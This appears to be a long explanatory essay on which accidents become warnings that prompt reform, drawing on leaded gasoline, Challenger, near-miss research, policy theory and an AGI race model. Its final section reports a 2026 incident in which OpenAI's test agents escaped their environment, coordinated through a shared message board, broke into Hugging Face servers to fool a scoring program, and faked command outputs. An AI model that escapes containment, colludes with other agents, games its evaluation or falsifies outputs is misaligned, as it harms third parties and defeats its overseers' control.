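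Doctors also lowered the blood lead level they considered worrying. According to *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, before 1970 they defined undue exposure as 60 micrograms per deciliter, a level at which children often had visible symptoms and could die. The threshold fell to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. By 2015 it was 5. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young American children had levels above 5.

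According to Kovarik, leaded gasoline left the American market in 1986, about sixty years after the committee's report. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) counts 117 countries that still used it in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead above 5 micrograms per deciliter as small children, and that the population had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person. They had to infer blood lead levels before 1976 from gasoline sales, so the total is approximate, but the harm was far greater than at Bayway.

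The two harms differed in visibility as well as speed. The workers breathed concentrated vapor and had dramatic symptoms, while a child who loses three IQ points looks like any other child. Other factors besides a growing understanding of slow harm also helped end the use of lead. Kovarik writes that sudden, deadly smogs in Pennsylvania and London revived interest in air pollution after the Second World War. From 1975, most new American cars also had catalytic converters, which leaded gasoline ruins.

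### Surprise and signal value

Bayway's death toll was small by the standards of 1920s industry. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that such an accident can cause more alarm than a much deadlier one if it has "signal value", meaning that people take it as a sign that a risk is poorly understood and that worse may follow. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone knows roughly how trains crash, but a minor reactor accident can change a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did. In an earlier exercise by Slovic and his colleagues, people judged that a bus crash with 27 deaths was less informative about the future than a partial meltdown with one.

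Bayway had high signal value. Newspapers wrote about a "mystery gas", and experts did not immediately recognize the symptoms as lead poisoning. The companies tried to make the danger sound familiar by telling reporters that the gas was only "ethyl" and was nothing new to science.

Slovic's surveys also showed that people find a risk more unsettling when its effects are delayed. Slow harm can therefore frighten people, but only after someone has pointed it out, and by then they may have used the product for years without apparent trouble. Signal value depends on what people believe about a technology, so it can fall as the technology becomes familiar, even if nobody understands the danger any better.

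### Damage that became routine

NASA's experience with the space shuttle shows how experts can get used to a danger they are watching closely. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. The rings were not supposed to burn at all. In November 1981, after the second flight, engineers found that gas had eaten into one. They studied the damage, decided the ring had enough margin and a backup, and kept flying. From early 1984, more than half of the flights came back with damage at these joints. In April 1985, gas burned through a ring at another joint and damaged its backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it before every flight.

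On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger in freezing weather. Their managers overruled them. The next morning a booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular account that managers knowingly broke them to meet a schedule. Each time engineers reported a sign of danger, officials acknowledged that the risk had grown, a review of the evidence found the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return then became part of the evidence for the next review. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal what it would once have treated as a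 warning. The warnings were easy to discount because good flights came between bad ones, much of the evidence was ambiguous, and damage became so frequent that another report of it no longer stood out.

A run of safe flights was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster. If the engineers were right, the chance of that was

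$$0.99^{24} \approx 0.79.$$

Twenty-four safe flights were almost certain if the managers' figure was right, and likely even if the engineers' figure was right, so the record was little help in telling a very safe vehicle from a dangerous one.

On the night before the Challenger launch, the discussion of temperature concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The commission that investigated the accident later included the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or colder had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than 0.5%. The repeated damage formed a pattern, but people could see it only if they counted the undamaged flights as well.

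After the Challenger disaster, NASA again grew used to a recurring fault. Foam insulation broke off the shuttle's fuel tank on more than 80% of the missions with usable photographs, and the agency came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing another seven people.

### Why near misses reassure

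Safe landings with damaged rings were near misses, and experiments suggest that people generally learn the wrong lesson from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager who escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated both clearly higher than the one who failed.

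In other experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but some participants also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In a version the two researchers described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, a severe dust storm was almost certain, and driving through it carried a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel failure. Three quarters of the participants who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

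Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants were responding to extra information, since surviving several storms is some evidence that the rover is sturdy. They found that people who knew about near misses had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but felt safer with the same estimate. If that is right, publishing a more accurate probability would do little to correct the effect.

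Expertise gives limited protection against complacency after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes research on floods and hurricanes in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

A near miss can make people less cautious if it leaves no visible damage. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), participants had to respond to an approaching hurricane. Those who had read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read nothing. A near miss with obvious damage did not have this effect. On PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, the researchers call these "resilient" near misses, which make people think the system can cope, and "vulnerable" near misses, which make people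 think it nearly failed. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city could be either, depending on how people describe it.

Most of this evidence comes from one small group of researchers and from hypothetical decisions, but it agrees with what Vaughan found among engineers making real ones.

### When repetition confirms a pattern

Repetition can also have the opposite effect, as when regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash. They probably reacted this way because hundreds of people had died, whereas every shuttle that flew with damaged O-rings before Challenger had returned safely. But deaths alone aren't enough to make the public see a pattern, and the seven deaths before Bayway didn't, because nobody outside the companies had connected them.

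The conclusions people drew from the previous incident probably matter as much. The second 737 MAX crash contradicted the FAA's judgment that its reminder to pilots would contain the risk. NASA's reviews, however, had concluded that some damage to the O-rings was acceptable, so NASA expected the next damaged ring, which seemed to confirm that its engineers understood the problem. A repeated failure is most persuasive when someone has said in advance that it should not happen. NASA could have done this with the launch constraint it imposed in 1985, but it let the people responsible for the boosters waive the constraint.

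### Gradual harm from AI

Job loss from AI could easily build up without being recognized as a warning, as lead in the air did. A company that stops hiring junior programmers doesn't have to announce it, and the people it would have hired never find out. If the company does lay people off, high interest rates or a weak product may explain the layoffs just as well. Most people also already expect AI to replace some workers, so another report of layoffs gives them little new information.

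Researchers can disagree about whether the harm has begun. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford, used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment in this group had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. A few weeks later, the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole, 33 months after the release of ChatGPT. Both findings could be correct, because a serious loss for one age group in a few occupations barely changes a national average. Similarly, the Ohio study of 1925 could not have detected a small effect on children.

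People may also hand over decisions to AI little by little. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control of its future this way without any AI system attempting to seize power. Governments and companies now have to consider people's interests partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, each organization has a reason to use it, and those that refuse will fall behind their competitors. As governments and companies need people less, they have less reason to serve them. AI systems could also shape the laws and culture through which people might object.

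The argument is theoretical, and people could notice the trend and vote to stop it while their votes still count. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, but no single step would look like a failure, so there would be no clear moment to object. Henderson's point about cars also applies here, because an organization that has dismissed the people who used to make its decisions cannot easily go back to relying on them.

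Slow changes of this kind become visible when somebody has measured the starting point. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop. Without the earlier figure, 22.4% might have seemed normal.

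Users may not complain about such a change even when it affects them directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or replace their judgment. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the potential for such harm increased over time, and users rated conversations with that potential higher than others. A developer that relied on user satisfaction to detect this problem would therefore miss it.

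### A run of small incidents

Small AI failures might make people take the larger danger less seriously, as happened with many people once they got used to the threats from Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. The experiments give this worry some support. The breaches that AI developers disclosed in 2026 apparently injured nobody, so they are the kind of near miss that people tend to find reassuring, and each new breach is less surprising than the last.

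In the worked example earlier, repeated accidents kept raising the estimated probability of danger. They stop having that effect on someone who comes to see occasional failures as normal even for a safe technology. Developers could make repeated failures harder to dismiss as normal by stating, after each one, what their fix should prevent and for how long, so that a repeat would be evidence that the fix had not worked.

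Even attentive people may misjudge the trend, because public incident databases list failures but not uneventful uses, much like the evidence that Thiokol's engineers discussed before the Challenger launch. Suppose that reported incidents double in a year while the number of tasks given to AI agents grows fourfold. The agents would be half as likely to fail on any one task but would do twice as much harm overall. If use had stayed flat, the same doubling would mean that the systems were getting worse. Only the developers have most of the figures needed to tell these cases apart.

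## What turns a recognized warning into reform

Many of the best-known accidents are well known because reform followed them, which makes them a biased sample for judging what leads to reform. Attributability, visibility, identifiable victims and speed all seem to matter in these accidents, but testing this requires comparing them with accidents that didn't lead to reform. Suppose an industry had 100 accidents and 20 of them led to reform. If 18 of those 20 were sudden, suddenness would look important to anyone who studied only those 20. But if 72 of the other 80 were also sudden, suddenness made no difference, because 90% of both groups were sudden.

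Hindsight makes the problem worse. The Therac-25 now looks like an obvious case of a faulty machine, but hardly anyone thought so for most of the first year. Hearings and inquiries also make a failure more visible, so the reform effort itself may have produced some of the visibility that seems to have caused the reform.

Comparing similar accidents that ended differently helps rule out some explanations. Three Mile Island and Church Rock happened in the same country, industry and year, so a change in the public mood can't easily explain why only one became a national warning. But the two accidents differed in several other ways, and historians chose the pair already knowing the outcome. Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to read about different events, but they measure opinions a few minutes later rather than changes in law. Researchers can also count every event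 of a given kind, including forgotten ones.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland wrote about "potential" focusing events to allow for those that are forgotten. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, explains that many disasters mobilize no one, and nobody can know beforehand which ones will.

### Kingdon's three streams

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*, which describes policymaking as three streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines each stream. The problem stream is the recognition that something is a problem policymakers should deal with. The policy stream is the development of proposals, which do best when they are well thought out and easy to carry out. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. When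 the three come together, advocates have a window in which they can get their proposal adopted. The window usually closes once the public and the press lose interest in the disaster.

A focusing event belongs to the problem stream, along with statistics about a problem and feedback on existing programs. A warning shot therefore supplies at most one of the three things that reform needs. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fit this account well, because each time a bill was already before Congress when the public became alarmed.

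Kingdon's account of policy streams is easier to apply to the past than to the future. After a law passes, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favorable mood, and if no law passes, the historian can conclude that one of them was missing. The streams are most useful as a list of things to check before an accident, such as whether anyone has drafted a proposal.

### Which disasters changed policy

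Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his research describe a model in which congressional attention to a disaster depends on press coverage, deaths and damage, the size of the affected area, how many groups speak up about it, and those groups' attitude toward existing policy. The model worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes because there was more "politics" around earthquakes.

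In congressional hearings that followed a particular earthquake, the main topic of testimony was disaster relief. In other earthquake hearings, it was the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal effort to limit damage from future earthquakes. For hurricanes, the main topic was relief in both kinds of hearing. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare summary of his work, Birkland attributed the difference between the two hazards to a broad, cohesive coalition in the earthquake field that pressed for measures to reduce harm in advance.

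The hurricane field lacked advocates even though it had plenty of experts. A likely reason is that future victims can't organize because nobody knows who they will be, while victims of the last hurricane need money to rebuild. Builders and homeowners, however, know exactly who would pay for stronger roofs. The federal earthquake program, which dates from 1977, gave seismologists and engineers funding and a reason to work together between disasters. Even so, Birkland notes in *Lessons of Disaster* that professionals knew of the earthquake threat outside California when most residents of those areas did not.

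People can blame somebody for oil spills and nuclear accidents, which gives advocates a stronger story. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. According to the book distributor Woodslane, Birkland found that public outrage at the highly visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. The Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990.

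The Exxon Valdez spill is evidence against treating attributability as a requirement for reform. Much of the early blame fell on the captain, who had been drinking and had left the bridge, so it was easy to blame operator error. The 1990 law nevertheless required new tankers to have double hulls. People who held the captain responsible could support this too, because a second hull limits the damage no matter why a ship runs aground. When a reform would help under either explanation of an accident, it can pass without agreement that the cause was systemic.

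Birkland found that Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the oil spill, which seems odd because the accident thoroughly changed nuclear regulation. Part of the explanation is probably that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could rewrite its own rules, so many of the reforms did not need a new law from Congress and would not appear in a count of statutes.

DeLeo and colleagues' review of later research offers some support for speed as a predictor. They report that an event's suddenness is consistently influential, especially when officials can avoid blame by claiming that nobody could have foreseen it. But researchers have mostly studied sudden disasters, and Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires suddenness, so this research can't show how much less influence slow events would have had.

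The review also finds that a window for reform tends to open as people gain experience of a problem, rather than after a single event. Attention can even make agreement harder. School shootings regularly dominate the news in the United States but seldom change policy, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

### COVID-19: recognition without much prevention

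DeLeo and colleagues tested whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. They counted how often the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* mentioned it and several earlier diseases, including Ebola and SARS, between 1995 and 2020. COVID-19 profoundly changed what journalists and legislators discussed. But it did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it developed over weeks, experts had long expected a pandemic, and the harm was not confined to one place or group.

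They also found that governments had not yet learned robust lessons from the pandemic that would apply to similar hazards. It was early to judge, since the article appeared in March 2021, but the 2026 essay that argues against waiting for AI warning shots reached much the same conclusion. Still, in May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, though the United States was leaving the organization and did not take part.

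Experts had proposed stockpiles, wastewater monitoring, and ultraviolet light to kill airborne viruses in buildings, so a lack of ideas was not the obstacle. Politics was more of an obstacle, at least in the United States, where masks and closures became partisan issues. Governments also spent enormous sums on the current outbreak, just as Congress concentrates on relief after a hurricane. DeLeo and colleagues warn that new laws alone do not show that anyone has learned from a disaster, because many only send more money to existing programs.

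### Experiments with bank scandals

In corporate scandals, as in AI failures, the company usually knows about the problem first. Birkland's definition would exclude such scandals because it requires officials and the public to learn of an event at almost the same time. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) calls this requirement too strict. Goldman Sachs knew that the market was collapsing in 2008 before the public did, but the financial crisis still focused attention on bank regulation.

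In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether reading about a bank scandal makes people want stricter rules. In early 2020 they surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 17,500 returned for a second survey, in which each read a randomly chosen news article. Some read about a real scandal at a bank in their own country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers. The control group read about the ordinary business of a retailer. Everyone then answered six questions about financial regulation, which the researchers combined into a scale from 1 to 5.

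There were five versions of the scandal article, and all of them increased support for regulation.

| Version of the article | Increase in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| The scandal alone | 0.10 |
| With comments from a left-wing party | 0.10 |
| With comments from a right-wing party | 0.13 |
| With an account of how banks influence their regulators | 0.12 |
| Centered on one particular victim | 0.11 |

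These effects are small, between 13% and 17% of a standard deviation, and the differences between versions could easily be due to chance, so the version about one victim did no better than the plain one. This experiment bears on regulation more directly than the ones on charitable giving, and it provides no evidence that an identified victim makes readers want stricter rules. Like those experiments, it doesn't show whether a victim helps a story reach the front page.

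The increase was not statistically significant in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. When the team repeated the test later in 2020 with different scandals, the average effect fell to 0.06, and they found no effect in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. They suggest that the approaching election may explain the American result and the particular article used may explain the German one. This is possible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results.

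One bank's misconduct made people more willing to regulate all banks. Longoni and colleagues, however, found that participants were less inclined to generalize from a brand's error than from an algorithm's. Together, these findings suggest that people can want rules for a whole industry without being sure that every company in it will fail the same way. A developer that describes an AI accident as its own corporate lapse may protect the technology's reputation and still bring regulation on its competitors.

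### Experiments with a technology scandal

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler ran a similar study on technology companies. They surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in March 2023 and again ten days later, and 3,986 people completed both surveys. In the second survey, some read about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The others read about an unremarkable retailer.

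Support for regulating technology companies rose in all four countries, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States but only 0.10 in the United Kingdom. The importance people attached to the issue rose by 0.44 on average. People on the left and right reacted about equally. Between the first and second surveys, the share of people who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% to 50% among centrists and conservatives who read about the scandal, and from 53% to 63% among progressives who did. These percentages compare readers' answers with their own earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison with the control group.

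Anger rose by 1.58 points, far more than anything else, and it accounts for nearly all of the other changes in the researchers' statistical model. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the bank study also found that the effect came through anger. The evidence for anger's role is less secure than the rest because the researchers could randomly assign the articles but not readers' anger. The technology article also reported that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have angered readers as much as the original breach.

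If reform depends on anger, an accident will lead to reform only if someone did something wrong. A model that fails even though its developer took every reasonable precaution might be stronger evidence of danger than one that fails because its developer was careless, but the careless developer would probably provoke more demand for regulation.

Neither article reports how long its effects lasted. The best available guide is Alexander Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, which combines 18 experiments that questioned people again later. After ten days, the effects were on average about half their original size, though Coppock expected the effects of new information to last longer than those of a change in emphasis. At that rate, an effect of 0.10 would shrink to only 0.05 in ten days, and legislatures usually take months to act. But the participants read about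 a scandal only once, whereas a real one can stay in the news for weeks.

Two American laws suggest that timing can compensate for this, because in each case a bill was far enough along for a brief burst of anger to push it through. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley law on corporate governance in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, although the House Republican majority had opposed it only weeks earlier. In 2010 Republicans dropped their filibuster of the Dodd–Frank financial reforms after a hearing about conflicts of interest at Goldman Sachs caused a media storm. The financial crisis itself had not been enough to produce strong regulation, according to Prospect's review of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*.

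Reform followed in these cases too. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler acknowledge that they do not explain which corporate scandals catch the public's attention. They cite research suggesting that luck matters in political scandals, because a revelation is less likely to become a scandal when the news is already crowded.

### Eight criteria for an AI warning shot

The 2026 essay against waiting for warning shots lists eight criteria that an AI event must meet to lead to effective action. Half concern how people react to the event, and only three match any of the four features.

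| Criterion | Meaning | Closest feature | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible given current knowledge | None | The event |
| Timely | It happens early enough for people to respond | None | The event |
| Visceral | It makes an impression on people | Visibility, identifiable victim | The audience |
| Sudden | Its effects appear within a short time | Speed | The event |
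| Unexpected | Observers had not predicted it | None | The audience |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Attributability | The audience |
| Producing backlash | People become hostile to further AI development | None | The audience |
| Response available | A policy is ready and has well-placed advocates | None | The political system |

The same event can pass some of these tests with one audience and fail them with another. A cyberattack by an AI agent might astonish a senator but not a security researcher who had been predicting it for years.

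The essay's version of attribution also differs from attributability. It requires only that people believe AI was responsible, even if it wasn't, whereas attributability depends on the evidence. A false belief could produce a law, but the law could lose support if investigators publish findings that contradict the belief. None of the eight criteria covers whether outsiders can check what happened, which is a serious omission when the developer holds most of the evidence.

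A list of eight requirements makes success look improbable almost automatically. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight with a probability of

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17.$$

A sudden event is also more likely to be visceral, so the criteria overlap and the true figure would be higher. Some of the criteria may not be necessary either. Oil spills, for example, were hardly unexpected in 1989. Backlash matters if the goal is to halt AI development, as it is in the essay, but the 1938 drug law passed without the public turning against medicine.

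The requirement that a response be available has better support from history and corresponds closely to Kingdon's policy stream. The essay leaves it out when grading particular scenarios because availability depends little on which event occurs. This also makes it the easiest criterion to influence, since advocates can draft a law and find sponsors before an accident, but nobody can arrange for the accident to be sudden or clearly attributable to AI.

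### Can rivalry cancel a warning?

A government might recognize a danger and have a law ready, but still refuse to slow down because a rival would get ahead. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) mathematically models this problem in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work that humans can. He concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose.

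In the model, two players are racing, and the leader is the one who deploys AGI first. Let $V$ be the value of a safe AGI, $\pi$ the probability that it is safe, and $S$ the share of the value that goes to the follower. The leader pays an investment cost $I$. If the AGI is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of $D$, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

for the leader and

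$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

for the follower. A player who wants to know whether to lead or follow compares the two. The disaster term, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

$$L - F = (1-2S)\pi V - I.$$

Suppose that AGI costs the leader 10 to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the leader gains 100 and the follower gets nothing. If it isn't, the disaster costs each player 200. The leader then expects $50 - 100 - 10 = -60$ and the follower expects $-100$, so leading is better by 40. Now suppose that a warning shot convinces both players that a disaster would cost 1,000. Their payoffs fall to $-460$ and $-500$, but leading is still better by 40, so the warning doesn't change either player's decision.

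Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from launching a first strike can expect to survive, so the destruction from a nuclear war is a reason to wait rather than attack. In the AGI race, as he describes it, waiting offers no protection because the rival's mistake would be just as deadly.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the players are equally likely to build a safe system, that they would suffer equally from a disaster, and that the winner takes nearly everything. Most importantly, it assumes that the race is already under way, so a player who holds back expects the rival to deploy. If both could hold back, each would get zero, which is much better than $-60$.

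Allowing for this possibility makes the decision depend again on the loss from a disaster. If that loss were 20, a player who deployed while the other waited could expect $50 - 10 - 10 = 30$, so each would be tempted to deploy even if it trusted the other to wait. If the loss were 200, the player who deployed could expect $-60$, so each would rather wait if the other does too. A warning shot that raised the estimated loss from 20 to 200 would therefore make a stable agreement possible, although each player would still need to know that the other was keeping to it.

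*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes racing but sets out the ranking of outcomes behind the usual case for it. For each side, racing alone is best, followed by neither side racing, then both racing, and being the only one not to race is worst. A sufficiently alarming warning could swap the first two, making mutual restraint the best outcome. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, whose 2025 model Tan discusses, likewise found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

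Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, when players can still choose whether to take part. That is a real difference, but rivals can also reach agreements during a race. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while they were still building weapons.

A warning shot can also matter within Tan's own equations. He treats it mainly as news about how bad a disaster would be, but people often learn more from an AI failure about how likely a disaster is, and that probability does not cancel out of the equations. In the example, leading is worthwhile only while the chance of a safe AGI is above 10%. If the failure convinced both players that the chance was 5%, the leader's advantage would be $5 - 10 = -5$, and neither would want to go first. The fall has to be large because the prize is ten times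 the investment. With a bigger prize, players would keep racing at even worse odds.

If each player thinks its own system is safer than the rival's, a warning can make the race faster. With no share for the follower, the advantage of leading becomes

$$L - F = \pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

A player that thinks its own chance of safety is 60% and its rival's is 50% gains an extra 20 from leading if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and an extra 100 if the loss would be 1,000. The more it fears a disaster, the more important leading seems. The effect reverses for a developer that has just watched its own model fail and concludes that its rival is more careful. Whether a warning speeds up or slows down the race therefore depends partly on whom people blame for it.

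Tan accepts that a warning could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could make only the leader forfeit money for deploying a system without a safety certificate, or require the winner to share the gains. In the example, giving the follower 40% of the value would remove the advantage of going first. He admits that no company or country could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still discourage some reckless deployments.

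Regulators have often dealt with rivalry more simply, by applying one rule to every competitor. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, no American airline could gain an advantage by continuing to fly it. The 1938 drug law covered every company that sold new drugs across state lines. Tan's argument is strongest for rivalry between countries, where no regulator has authority over both sides.

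## Accidents caused by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as running code or using websites. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot", while several security specialists blamed a badly built test. Both companies and two outside research groups published long accounts of the breach, so the evidence is unusually good for an AI accident.

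### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble began during tasks unrelated to hacking. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, on 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files from the internet that the agent could not access. The agent tried to get the files through an internal service that supplied software packages, failed, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a file about proteins, left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately were now communicating through the service.

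By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the public internet. An OpenAI team noticed this and the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a second missed chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to agents moving through the network and decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

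The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities, and it let some agents reason far longer than its products allow. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

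METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents found a way to produce the answer to any task within four hours, without solving it. But because the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

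Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Agents also broke further into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a monitoring tool.

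Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on 20 July it found their connection to the intrusion. It admitted this publicly on 21 July and published its full report on 26 August.

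### How the breach scores on the four features

The breach was sudden. The main intrusion took a weekend, and the public learned of it and of OpenAI's part in it within six days. The two months of earlier trouble became widely known only afterward, so most people had no chance to get used to the problem gradually.

The known victim of the intrusion was a company, Hugging Face, and no person is known to have been hurt. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the models its users download. Hugging Face provided evidence rather than a person to sympathize with, much as the transcripts provided evidence in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. It had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and it published its findings before OpenAI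 knew that its own models were involved.

That made the breach far more visible than most failures inside an AI company. The agents had picked a target with skilled security staff and a habit of publishing. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's network, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the breach.

Outsiders still relied on OpenAI to explain the agents' motives, and its first explanation was wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Other AI executives soon demanded more detail, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. After METR and Redwood read the transcripts, the public learned that the agents had tried to fool the scorer.

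The two groups' access also had limits. Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Under their agreement, they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the company's response. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command, apparently as small trials, so the transcripts themselves needed checking. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. These matter for assigning blame, because misbehavior by an agent told to succeed at all costs is weaker evidence of a general tendency than misbehavior by one told to stay within the test.

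Attributability is the hardest feature to score. Hugging Face could tell from the speed and number of actions that an AI system had carried out the attack. But it referred to an "attacker", informed the police, and wondered whether somebody had used an open-weight model or removed the restrictions on a commercial one. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift toward hacking led by AI. The attack looked like misuse rather than an accident for five days, until OpenAI explained that nobody had ordered it. After that, few people doubted that AI agents had done it, but there was disagreement about whether the agents or the people testing them were the problem.

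### A badly built test

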